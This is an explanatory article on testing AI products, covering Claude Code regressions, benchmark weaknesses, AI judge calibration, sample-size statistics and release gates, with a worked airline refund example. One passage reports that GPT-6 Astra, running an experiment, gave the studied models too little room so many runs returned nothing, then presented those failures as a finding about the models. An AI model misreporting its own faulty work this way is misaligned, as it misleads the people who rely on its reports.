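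The effort setting controls how long Claude reasons before it acts. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default to high. Some users found that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium.

Anthropic had tested this change. Its evals showed slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits on most tasks, and none of the occasional very long waits. Users also got more work out of their usage limits. But Anthropic misjudged the trade-off between quality and speed, and users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change with a start-up notice and a selector, but most people kept the default. Anthropic restored high effort as the default on April 7, after five weeks.

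An eval can measure how much quality falls, but not how much of a fall programmers will accept for a faster answer. Separate scores for long, difficult tasks might have helped, since a small average loss can hide a large one on the tasks where people most want a strong model. Anthropic now sets the default at high for most models and one step higher for Opus 4.7. It promises a wider set of evals, a trial period and a gradual rollout for any future change that might trade intelligence for something else.

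**A bug in idle sessions.** Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. It also caches recent conversations, which makes the next request cheaper and faster to process. The cached copy expires after an hour without activity, and the model then has to process the whole conversation again. On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to reduce that cost by removing old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour.

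Instead, the program removed Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, the program removed even the reasoning from the current step. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The repeated removals also caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

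The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Evidently none of these covered a session that had sat idle for over an hour and then continued for several turns. A test that checked only the first reply after the break would have passed, because removing the old reasoning was the intended behaviour on that turn. Testing the later turns needn't take an hour, because an engineer can move the test system's clock forward.

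Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

Anthropic responded by having more of its staff use the exact version customers get. It also gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With access to all the relevant code, the newer Opus 4.7 model found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't, so Anthropic is letting the reviewer see more of the surrounding code, which should help with similar bugs. Anthropic didn't announce a test for long-idle sessions, which would be the most direct protection against this bug.

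Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, found no regression in the evals it ran, and released the line with the model on April 16.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evals after each removal. One of those evals showed a 3% drop from one line for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed that line on April 20. The eval that found the fault existed, or at least could have existed, when the line went live. Running the original evals for more weeks wouldn't have found it. Those evals must have sampled too narrow a range of work, and they had apparently not isolated the effect of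 this line.

Anthropic wrote the line to address a habit of Opus 4.7, but it also applied unnecessarily to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic now runs a broad test suite for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, continues the line-by-line tests, and has told its developers to restrict instructions meant for one model to that model.

### Keeping the suite useful

Removing an instruction can do as much damage as adding one. Anthropic gives the example of an insurer that uses Claude Code to maintain its customer website. The project's instruction file tells Claude not to log the full contents of requests and responses, because they may contain personal details. An engineer who wants a shorter file deletes the instruction, which looks redundant because other safeguards already keep any field marked as personal out of the logs.

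The change triggers the test suite. One test asks Claude to add logging to the page that shows the status of a claim, and this time Claude logs the entire response. The script that looks for marked fields passes because no field in the response is marked. A second check, which examines the log itself, fails because a free-text field from the test's made-up claim contains a customer's name and phone number. Failing one of the five checks blocks the change until the engineer puts the line back.

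Anthropic recommends that after each incident in real use, the team responsible for it write a new eval that stays in the suite. A test that repeats the original incident exactly protects only against an exact repeat. After the Claude Code bug, for example, useful tests would cover everything that depends on how long a session has been idle. Anthropic also suggests measuring how long it takes to turn an incident into a permanent test, and comparing the regressions the suite catches with those that reach users. If the airline's tests caught 18 regressions in a year and passengers found six more, the suite would have caught 75% of the known regressions. The true figure would be lower, since some regressions go unnoticed.

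Other tests enter the regression suite only after the assistant has learned to pass them. The airline might write a set of family-booking cases that its assistant mostly fails, use them to guide improvements, and promote them to the suite once the assistant handles them dependably. A short run of successes is not enough to show this. If the assistant gets a task right only 80% of the time, it will fail one run in five on average even if nothing has changed, and engineers will waste time looking for a regression that never happened.

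If a suite contains only tasks the current model already solves, a better model can't score higher. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic says this was because Qodo's evals allowed a single attempt at short coding tasks and didn't capture the model's gains on longer work. Qodo then built new tests that did. A developer with outdated tests can hold back a good version only because the old one already gets full marks.

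### Why public benchmarks can't replace a product's own tests

The three faults in Claude Code were all in the product around the model. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API weren't affected. A public benchmark run through the API would have given normal scores throughout March and April, while Claude Code's users were complaining.

Public benchmarks can also mislead a company that is choosing a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into a single index. It also tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades them by the standards it applies to employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models this way and found that none met those standards, not even the two in the title, which lead the index.

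In an earlier round, in October 2026, the predecessors of those two models had the best scores, meeting an average of 65% of an employee's requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that a manager would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing, and it then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A benchmark that graded the experiment on whether it ran and produced a report might have passed it.

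Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful models are in practice. Benchmarks often compare models with earlier models instead of with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models with the benchmark in mind. Epoch's own test is also limited, because the October round used 11 tasks and the grades reflect one organisation's preferences. An airline shouldn't assume that the better model for Epoch's charts is also better at refunds, or that a model at the top of an index will handle refunds well enough.

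An index has the same averaging problem as the airline's own scores. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) breaks down Epoch's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Even the overall lead is uncertain, because *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.1 a score of 166 rather than 164. It also reports that, of the eight benchmarks in Epoch's latest reviews, Epoch verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to rate the other four.

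Even a benchmark that covers many professions may not show whether a model can perform a product's critical functions. The research firm SemiAnalysis worked with 14 specialist data suppliers on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from 11 fields including law, finance and chip design. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, and customer service isn't one of them.

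Public scores are still useful for deciding which models to try. A company can then run its own tests, as Box, which stores and searches business documents, does with each leading model. Box's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sets a new bar for enterprise content intelligence* describes tests in which the model works inside an agent that finds documents, reads spreadsheets and images, and writes reports as it would for a customer. With identical agent settings, Fable 5 scored 83% and the older Opus 4.8 scored 79%, with the gains mostly in drafting reports, financial analysis and reasoning across documents. Box published the comparison to praise a supplier's new model, so it may have chosen flattering highlights, but the method is sound because only the model changed.

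### The cost of testing

Some developers object that all this slows them down and still leaves gaps. They are right about the gaps, because no list of tests can include every request that 100,000 people a day will think of. Anthropic concedes that automated evals create false confidence when they don't match real use. For example, weeks of testing Claude Code's word limit found no problems, which made Anthropic more confident about the change, but the tests were too narrow to evaluate it.

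The objection about speed is weaker, because the tests run quickly. If each of the airline's 500 tests lasted two minutes and it ran 50 at once, it would have results in 20 minutes. It could run a small set after every edit and the full suite overnight and before each release. Most of the effort is staff time spent writing the tests, investigating failures and retiring cases that no longer match the airline's policy.

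In return, the airline can change its product sooner. Anthropic says that when a better model comes out, teams without evals face weeks of testing, while teams with them can learn its strengths, adjust their prompts and upgrade in days. Anthropic offers no measurements to support this comparison, and it sells models, so it gains when customers upgrade quickly. But the reasoning is sound, because a team without a suite has to rediscover by hand everything its product is supposed to do each time the model changes. DoorDash's engineers had a suite when they replaced their assistant's model, so they could check each fix against the same cases.

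That benefit grows with the number of upgrades, so a large suite is least worthwhile for a prototype that may be dropped within the month. Anthropic accepts that teams can get surprisingly far early on with manual checks and intuition. An assistant that already pays refunds is well past that stage. Its suite will still miss some faults, so the airline needs other safeguards too, including a gradual rollout and someone who reads real conversations every week.

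## How far a test score can be trusted

Suppose the airline tests a new version of its assistant and the grader passes 90% of the answers. The true share of good answers may be different for two reasons. The grader may have passed bad answers or failed good ones, and the tests are only a sample of what passengers will ask, so a different sample could have given a different score. Adding tests reduces the sampling error but not the grading error, because a faulty grader keeps making the same kinds of mistakes.

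### Code, model and human graders

Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, using an AI model (a "judge") where code can't do the job, and using people mainly to check the other graders.

| Grader | Use in the airline's tests | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Checking the amount and recipient in the payment records | Rejects a correct result in a form its writer didn't expect |
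| AI judge | Deciding whether an explanation of the fare rules is right | Makes mistakes in both directions, and may grade the same answer differently twice |
| Person | Settling disputed cases and checking the judge | Slow and expensive |

Anthropic also advises grading the result rather than the steps, since agents often find valid routes that nobody anticipated. The airline needs an exception for identity checks, because it counts a refund paid without a check as wrong even when the money reaches the right passenger. Anthropic suggests having judges grade each quality, such as accuracy or tone, separately and letting them answer "Unknown". The airline should pass the cases marked "Unknown" to a person, because leaving them out would probably remove the hardest cases from the score.

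Grading faults can change a score substantially. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, an account by the benchmark's makers, reports that replacing their standard harness with Claude Code, which is less restrictive, raised the score to 78%. Regrading eight tasks by hand and dropping a ninth, which nobody could reproduce because its dataset had disappeared from the web, added another 17 points, bringing the score to 95%.

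Some of the grading faults came from an attempt to be lenient. The makers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range predicted from the results. When all three results were identical, the range had no width, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Anthropic mentions an answer of 96.12 that failed because the expected value was 96.124991….

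Nobody noticed these faults when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored about 20%, because genuine failures far outnumbered false ones. By the time Opus 4.5 reached 78%, faults in the benchmark caused roughly three-quarters of its remaining failures. An assistant should pass nearly every test in a regression suite, so a large share of the failures there may also be false. When a test fails, somebody should read the conversation before blaming the new version.

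The airline should also reread a random sample of passes, because correcting wrongly failed answers can only raise the score. Graders also pass bad work. τ-bench, according to the CORE-Bench account, once counted empty responses as successes. Some tasks reward the wrong behaviour. According to Anthropic, the evaluation group METR found tasks that told agents to reach a certain score but required them to exceed it, which penalised the models that followed the instructions.

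### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Two numbers describe a judge that marks answers as good or bad. Sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. The observed pass rate mixes good answers that the judge rightly passed with bad ones that got through:

observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

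true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way.

Suppose the airline's judge passes 98% of good answers but fails only 60% of bad ones. If its score is 90%, the true share of good answers is (0.90 − 0.40)/0.58, or about 86%, so passengers get 14 bad answers in every hundred instead of ten. The judge also makes changes look smaller. Its score falls by only 0.58 points for each point of true decline, so a five-point drop appears as 2.9 points, and a team that tolerates a three-point fall in the score would release the worse version. When the true share is above about 95%, the judge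 fails more good answers than it passes bad ones, so its score is too low.

Measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity requires people to grade some of the same answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers to calibrate GPT-5.4 as a judge of whether two items were similar. It correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. With only 70 similar pairs, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 95%. The study's final intervals include this uncertainty, but they still depend on the assumption that the judge was equally accurate on all 65,704 pairs it later graded.

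Since people have to grade answers anyway, the airline could skip the judge and use their grades directly. Lee and colleagues worked out that a judge equally good at recognising right and wrong answers has to be correct more than about 85% of the time before its corrected score can be more precise than a plain average of the same number of human grades. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark. The airline's judge isn't good enough either. If people graded 200 randomly chosen answers, the average of their grades would have a margin of error of 4.8 points. The corrected judge score would have a margin of 5.3 points, even if the judge graded an unlimited number of further answers.

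The judge becomes worthwhile if the airline can calibrate it once and reuse the result for many releases. That works only if the judge makes the same mistakes on every version's answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing a calibration can fail badly. It compares two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw grades from one judge, Mistral Large, placed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those grades with one calibration for both models widened the gap to 33 points. The 95% interval around that result excluded zero, so the wrong ranking would have looked statistically significant.

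The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one, the bottom of the correction formula, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. A coin toss would score zero. Dividing by such a small number magnifies every mismatch between the calibration and the answers under test. Fiedler had better results with a method called PPI++, which starts from human grades of each model's own answers:

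estimate = human average on the graded answers + λ × (judge's average on all test answers − judge's average on the graded answers).

The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, which leaves the average of the human grades. With Mistral Large as judge, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points. For the airline, the lesson is to hand-grade some answers from each new version and check that the judge grades them as well as it graded answers from earlier versions.

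A judge like this can't enforce the refund limit at all. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a true failure limit into the limit that a judge's reports should meet:

reported limit = false-alarm rate + (detection rate − false-alarm rate) × true limit.

The airline's judge wrongly fails 2% of good answers and detects 60% of bad ones, so it would fail 2.06% of answers from an assistant at the true limit of 0.1% and 2.00% from a flawless one. To make sure that a bad version rarely passes, the method lowers the reported limit to allow for uncertainty about the judge. By its formula, the airline would need more than 150,000 hand-graded good answers to give a flawless assistant a 50% chance of passing. The method is practical for looser limits, such as the 25% limit that the paper illustrates with 100 human-graded answers, but the airline should check refunds with code.

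### What a clean run can prove

Even with a perfect grader, chance affects the score. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true one. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent tests, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 90% on 500 tests has a standard error of 1.3 points, so its 95% confidence interval extends 2.6 points (1.96 standard errors) either way.

That formula doesn't work when no test fails, because it gives an error of zero. Instead, the airline can calculate the highest failure rate at which a run with no failures would still be plausible. If each refund fails with probability *f*, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on *f* of about 3/*n*.

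| Refund tests, all passed | Rules out failure rates above about | Wrong refunds a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 500 |
| 299 | 1% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |

The harm-weighted suite in the previous section had 101 refund tests. If all of them pass, the airline can rule out only failure rates above about 2.9%. That rate would mean 290 wrong refunds a day, 29 times the airline's limit. To show that a version meets the limit of 0.1%, the airline needs 2,995 passes and no failures. If each test takes two minutes and 50 run at once, that takes two hours.

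The clean-run rule also rejects good versions. An assistant that gets 0.02% of refunds wrong, a fifth of the limit, would have a 45% chance of failing at least one of 2,995 tests. The airline could instead run about 7,750 tests and allow up to three failures. A version at the limit would be just as unlikely to pass, but this rule would reject the good version only about 7% of the time. The testing would take five hours.

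Grader errors also add to the uncertainty from small samples. If the code checks detect only half of all wrong refunds, 2,995 tests with no detected failures rule out failure rates above 0.2%. If the checks detected every wrong refund, the same result would rule out rates above 0.1%.

These bounds apply only to requests like the ones in the tests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of that work.

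The airline needs both. For its list of past incidents, benchmark accuracy is enough, because the aim is to keep those particular faults from returning. The refund limit has to hold for future passengers, so the airline should test it on a random sample of real requests, with the personal details replaced. Past incidents would be a poor substitute, since they include only the kinds of refund that have already gone wrong.

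NIST has also drafted broader guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 31, 2026. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalising a result beyond what the benchmark was meant to measure.

### Repeated runs and related tests

The 2,995 refund tests have to be independent, meaning the result of one gives no hint about another. Running 30 refund cases 100 times each wouldn't meet that condition. It would show how dependable the assistant is on those 30 cases but little about any others.

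According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a score varies partly because a model gives different answers to the same question and partly because some questions are harder than others. Asking each question more than once reduces only the first kind of variation. In the paper's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, asking four times cuts it in half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

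Miller advises against switching off the model's randomness during tests unless the product will also run that way. Without randomness, the model might always get a question right that it used to get right 60% of the time, and always get one wrong that it used to get right 40% of the time. In his true-or-false example, this triples the part of the variance that repeating the test can't remove. A single run is no more precise than before, and repeating it no longer improves the precision.

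Different tests can also be related. If the airline translates one refund request into five languages, a misunderstanding of the fare rules will probably cause all five to fail. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. When each cluster contains *m* tests and the correlation between results within a cluster is ρ,

effective number of tests = actual number / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The airline's 3,000 tests consist of 600 refund requests in five languages each. With a correlation of 0.5 between results for the same request, they carry about as much information as 1,000 independent tests. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports an experiment that ran 36 editing tasks 13 times each, for 468 comparisons per model. Given the correlations in the paper, these were worth 38 to 195 independent comparisons, depending on the model and the measure.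 The paper concludes that more tasks would have helped, but more repeats would not.

Ignoring clusters makes a score look more precise than it is. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each reading passage, tripled once he accounted for the shared passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that were true of the airline's 500 tests, the true margin would be between 4.4 and 6.6 points, not 2.6.

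A problem in the test environment can make otherwise unrelated tests fail together. Anthropic gives the example of several runs that fail because the machine is short of memory. If the airline's simulated payment service crashed for ten minutes, 250 tests could fail, and this could be mistaken for a collapse in the product's quality.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose the old version handles 90% of ordinary conversations well and the new one 87%. The airline wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, called 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference in either direction when there is none. If it tests each version on a separate set of tasks, each set needs

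n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²,

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates and *d* is the difference between them. That is about 1,770 tasks per version.

Giving both versions the same tasks is much more efficient, because tasks that both versions pass or both fail drop out of the comparison. Only the changes count. If *s* is the share of tasks whose result changes, the airline needs

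n = (1.96√s + 0.84√(s − d²))² / d².

If 5% of tasks newly fail and 2% are newly fixed, *s* is 7% and *d* is still three points, so about 610 tasks are enough. For pass-or-fail results, Jarmak recommends McNemar's test, which takes the number of newly failing tasks minus the number of newly fixed ones and divides it by the square root of their sum. With 30 newly failing and 12 newly fixed, the result is 18/√42, or 2.8, which is above the usual cut-off of 1.96.

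The number of tasks saved depends on how many results change by chance. If 8% of tasks newly fail and 5% are newly fixed, the net fall is still three points, but the airline needs about 1,130 tasks to detect it. In this example 13% of results change, the same share Liu and Han saw when they ran the same harness twice on hard programming tasks.

Repeated runs reduce this noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that random variation in their answers usually contributed more to the uncertainty than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by 11 points for an ordinary comparison to detect the difference. Comparing them problem by problem lowered that to eight points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowered it to between two and four. Miller's formula gives a similar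 result for a hypothetical test of 198 questions, where asking each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Even with these methods, detecting a change in rare failures takes many tests. If an update doubled wrong refunds from 0.1% to 0.2%, detecting the increase would take about 23,500 refund tests per version with a separate test set for each. With a shared set, it would take about 7,850 per version, provided the update fixed none of the old failures. Sometimes only live traffic can supply enough cases, which is one reason to release in stages.

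### Answers that newly fail

If an update breaks 5% of test cases and fixes 2%, the average score falls three points, just as it would if the update broke 3% and fixed none, but more users lose something that used to work. An update can also cause new failures when the average rises. People learn what a product does well and stop checking its work on those tasks. They may also have built other software on top of it, which the new mistakes can break.

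In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues studied such losses, which they called negative flips, in image-recognition software. They trained the same type of model twice from different random starting points. Both versions were 78.3% accurate, but their results differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those changes went each way, replacing one version with the other would leave average accuracy unchanged, but the new version would get wrong 5.2% of all images that the old one had got right. With the formula given earlier, which divides by only the images the old version got right, the figure is 6.6%. Upgrading from AlexNet, an early design, to the far more accurate ResNet-152 still caused negative flips on about 3% of images.

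They then tried to prevent negative flips during training. Giving extra weight to images that the old model got right hardly helped. Training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, with more weight on the cases where the old one was right, cut negative flips from 6.4% of images to 2.4%, while the overall error rate stayed close to 30%. Averaging the outputs of several models cut negative flips to 1.7%, but the combined system was about 15 times as large.

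Two recent papers extend this work. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) examines the margin, which is how clearly a model prefers its chosen answer over the alternatives. When margins shrink, a slight shift during an update can turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) gives a model that answers questions about images the option to decline, and sets the threshold for declining so that it limits the loss of previously correct answers. If the airline taught its assistant to pass doubtful refunds to staff, it could likewise limit what share of the refunds the assistant used to handle correctly now goes to staff.

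Another approach is to predict the flips and send risky requests back to the old model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* tested this on updates to small open models. The new model's confidence predicted flips best on multiple-choice questions, while measures of how far it had moved from the old model were more useful for code. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model produced a clear net gain in only one of three trials (1.8 points), because the fallback also discarded correct new answers. The method uses data from inside the model, which a company renting a model from a provider usually can't see.

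So the airline will mostly have to find negative flips by testing, and many of those it finds will be false. If the assistant passes each of 500 tests 95% of the time, about 24 tests will go from pass to fail between two runs of the same version, and about 24 will go the other way. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) separates real changes from noise with the Reliable Change Index, a method from clinical psychology for judging whether an individual patient has changed by more than measurement error. The paper runs each question many times on both versions and divides the change in the success rate by the standard error of that change. Suppose a refund case succeeds in 19 of 20 runs on the old version and 12 of 20 on the new one. A simple form of the index gives 2.9, which indicates a real decline. A fall from 19 to 17 gives only 1.1, which could be noise. The airline should use fresh runs for this and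 exclude the run that first raised suspicion, because it chose the case on the basis of that failure.

Forbidding negative flips altogether would go too far. As Yan and colleagues note, a developer can always avoid them by keeping the old model, along with all its mistakes. It makes more sense for the airline to investigate every confirmed new failure involving refunds, cancellations or emergencies, and to weigh losses against gains for baggage questions.

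### False alarms from many checks

The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of checks. At 5% per check, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from the 26% calculated earlier for six independent measures to 64% (1 − 0.95^20) for 20. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) discusses the same problem when a team compares several candidates. Five candidate prompts make ten pairs, and the largest difference among them will often be due to chance.

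The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each check. A check's p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing has changed. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest of 20 with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more permissive and limits the expected share of alarms that are false. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, offers both methods and applies them to every comparison, not only those a user chooses to report.

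These corrections also make real regressions easier to miss, because they require stronger evidence. The comparison with 610 tasks had an 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall. If it is one of 20 checks and the cut-off is lowered to 0.05/20, that chance drops to about 41%. A developer worried about breaking critical functions may not want to miss more regressions in exchange for fewer false alarms.

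The airline can do better by keeping the 5% cut-off and rerunning any check that raises an alarm, using a fresh set of tasks. It counts a regression only if the second test also shows one. A sound version then causes about one rerun per release on average and has roughly a 5% chance of failing at least one check twice. A real three-point fall has a 64% chance of being confirmed. But the airline has to fix this procedure in advance and never rerun a check just because it dislikes the result, because extra attempts give a bad version more chances to pass. In the earlier example with 100 conversations and three failures allowed, the bad version had a 14% chance of passing a single test, but would have a 36% chance of passing at least one of three separate tests.

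The refund limit needs no such correction. Tests must show that the new version's failure rate is low enough, and the version must also pass the separate limits for cancellations and emergencies. Adding requirements can't make a bad version more likely to pass, though it does give a good version more chances to fail by bad luck.

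## Turning results into a decision to release, hold or reject

The airline needs rules for acting on its test results. Before anyone sees a score, it should decide which results can stop a release and which are only for information, how much to leave to judgement, and who may overrule the outcome.

### Three possible outcomes

A gate that can only pass or fail a version handles weak evidence poorly. In the refund test described earlier, the airline runs about 7,750 requests and allows up to three failures. A version with a failure rate exactly at the 0.1% limit would fail about eight requests on average, so a version that fails five could still be within the limit, but the airline hasn't proved that it is. Fourteen failures would be strong evidence against a version, since one at the limit would do that badly less than 3% of the time. The airline can therefore release a version after three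 or fewer failures, hold it after four to 13, and reject it after 14 or more.

During a hold, passengers keep the old version. Engineers read the failed conversations, then either fix the fault or run a second batch of tests under a rule they chose in advance. A hold also needs a deadline, after which it becomes a rejection. The airline's rules might look like this:

| Result | What happens | Who may overrule it |
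|---|---|---|
| Refunds, cancellations or emergencies clearly over their limits | Reject | Nobody |
| Too little evidence on any of those functions | Hold and test more | Nobody |
| Baggage and fare answers worse than in the best earlier version | Hold | The head of customer service, in writing |
| A tester objects to how the new version behaves | Hold for up to three days | The head of customer service, in writing |
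| Slightly slower or curter replies | Record and release | No approval needed |

If executives think a limit is too strict, they can change it for later releases, but not in the week that a version fails it.

Fixed thresholds are quick to apply and hard to argue with, which matters most when a launch date is close. But they miss faults that nobody wrote a test for. People can notice these, although their judgement is more easily swayed by pressure. The airline uses fixed limits where a failure costs money or endangers somebody, and allows judgement elsewhere.

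### A gate that made 38 decisions

Maiorano published every decision that one automatic gate made over four weeks. The product was the marketing assistant mentioned earlier, in which eight cooperating agents answer questions using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Each code change merged into the main version started the tests, and a typical run took about seven minutes. The gate used five measures:

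| Measure | Needed for release | Rejected below |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a flagged fault | 80% | 56% |
| Research conversations in which the assistant kept the context | 90% | 63% |
| Safety tests passed | 95% | 66.5% |
| Answers citing evidence, where the task required it | 80% | 56% |
| Time within which 95% of answers arrived | Under 15 seconds | No separate figure |

A version had to meet all five targets to be released. The gate rejected it if any score fell below 70% of its target, and put it on hold for engineers to examine if it missed by less.

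Setting the rejection line at 70% of the target is too lenient for serious functions. Maiorano's assistant could fail a third of its safety tests and still be held rather than rejected. If the airline used the same rule with a target of 99.9% correct refunds, it would reject a version only when more than 3,000 refunds a day went wrong. A multiple of the permitted failures, such as two or three times the limit, makes more sense as the rejection line.

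The gate's own code also needs testing. Maiorano's printed pseudocode treats a higher number as better for every measure, including response time. Read literally, it would reject any version that answered within 10.5 seconds and hold any that took longer but still met the 15-second target, so it would have approved none of the 38 runs. The logged decisions show that the working software didn't have this error. A team can check for such errors by running its gate on a few made-up sets of results and confirming that each decision is correct.

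The gate approved 36 runs, rejected two and held none. In both rejected runs, the assistant cited evidence in only 50% of the cases that required it. Every other score met its target, and task success was 100%. Maiorano recalculated the decisions with some measures removed. Without the evidence measure, both rejected runs would have passed. Removing the safety measure changed no decisions.

### How much the 38 runs can prove

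The study covers one company's internal product, which had no outside customers yet, so nobody could compare the gate's decisions with harm to users. The gate rejected only the first two of the 38 runs. Both used the same 59 tests and had the same evidence score, so they may be one fault counted twice. The gate passed the other 36 runs, as would a gate that approved everything.

Maiorano reports that the full gate let through no "severe" failures, while simpler gates let through two. The full gate couldn't have let one through, because a build counted as severe when the full gate rejected it. The finding that no approved build later triggered a rejection has the same weakness, since the gate also determined those rejections.

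The study also can't show that the thresholds were well placed. Apart from the two rejections, the lowest evidence score was 86%, so any rejection line above 50% and up to 86% would have produced the same decisions. Maiorano based the 80% target on earlier runs, which usually scored between 88% and 95%, but he also refers to the two rejections that the threshold was meant to catch. If he chose the threshold with those failures in mind, the fact that it caught them isn't evidence that it was well placed.

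Maiorano doesn't state how many tests the evidence measure used. The reported scores of 50%, 86% and 90% could come from as few as two, seven and ten tests, or from more. The number matters because a build that really cited evidence 80% of the time would score 50% or lower about 18% of the time on four tests and 3% of the time on ten. Two such scores in a row, followed by a long series of perfect ones, suggest a real fault that somebody fixed. But with so few tests, the measure would be too coarse to tell 75% from 85%. Maiorano has published anonymised records of all 38 runs, which might be enough to work out the number of tests.

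The safety score was 97% in every run with 59 tests, 98% in every run with 88, and 96% in every run with 106, so it changed only when the tests changed. The releases may not have affected safety, or the tests may have been too easy or too rigid to detect a change. The context score was 100% in every run. The results therefore don't show whether two of the five measures, safety and context, can detect a bad build.

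Maiorano also asked two people and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to grade 60 individual answers without seeing the gate's verdicts. The gate had failed 20 of them and passed 40. He compared the graders using Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The model judge and the gate agreed on 63% of the answers, but chance would give 58%, so their kappa was 0.13. The two people had kappas of 0.17 and 0.00 with the gate, and 0.36 with each other. The figures imply that the person with a kappa of zero accepted 90% of the answers the gate had passed and 90% of those it had failed.

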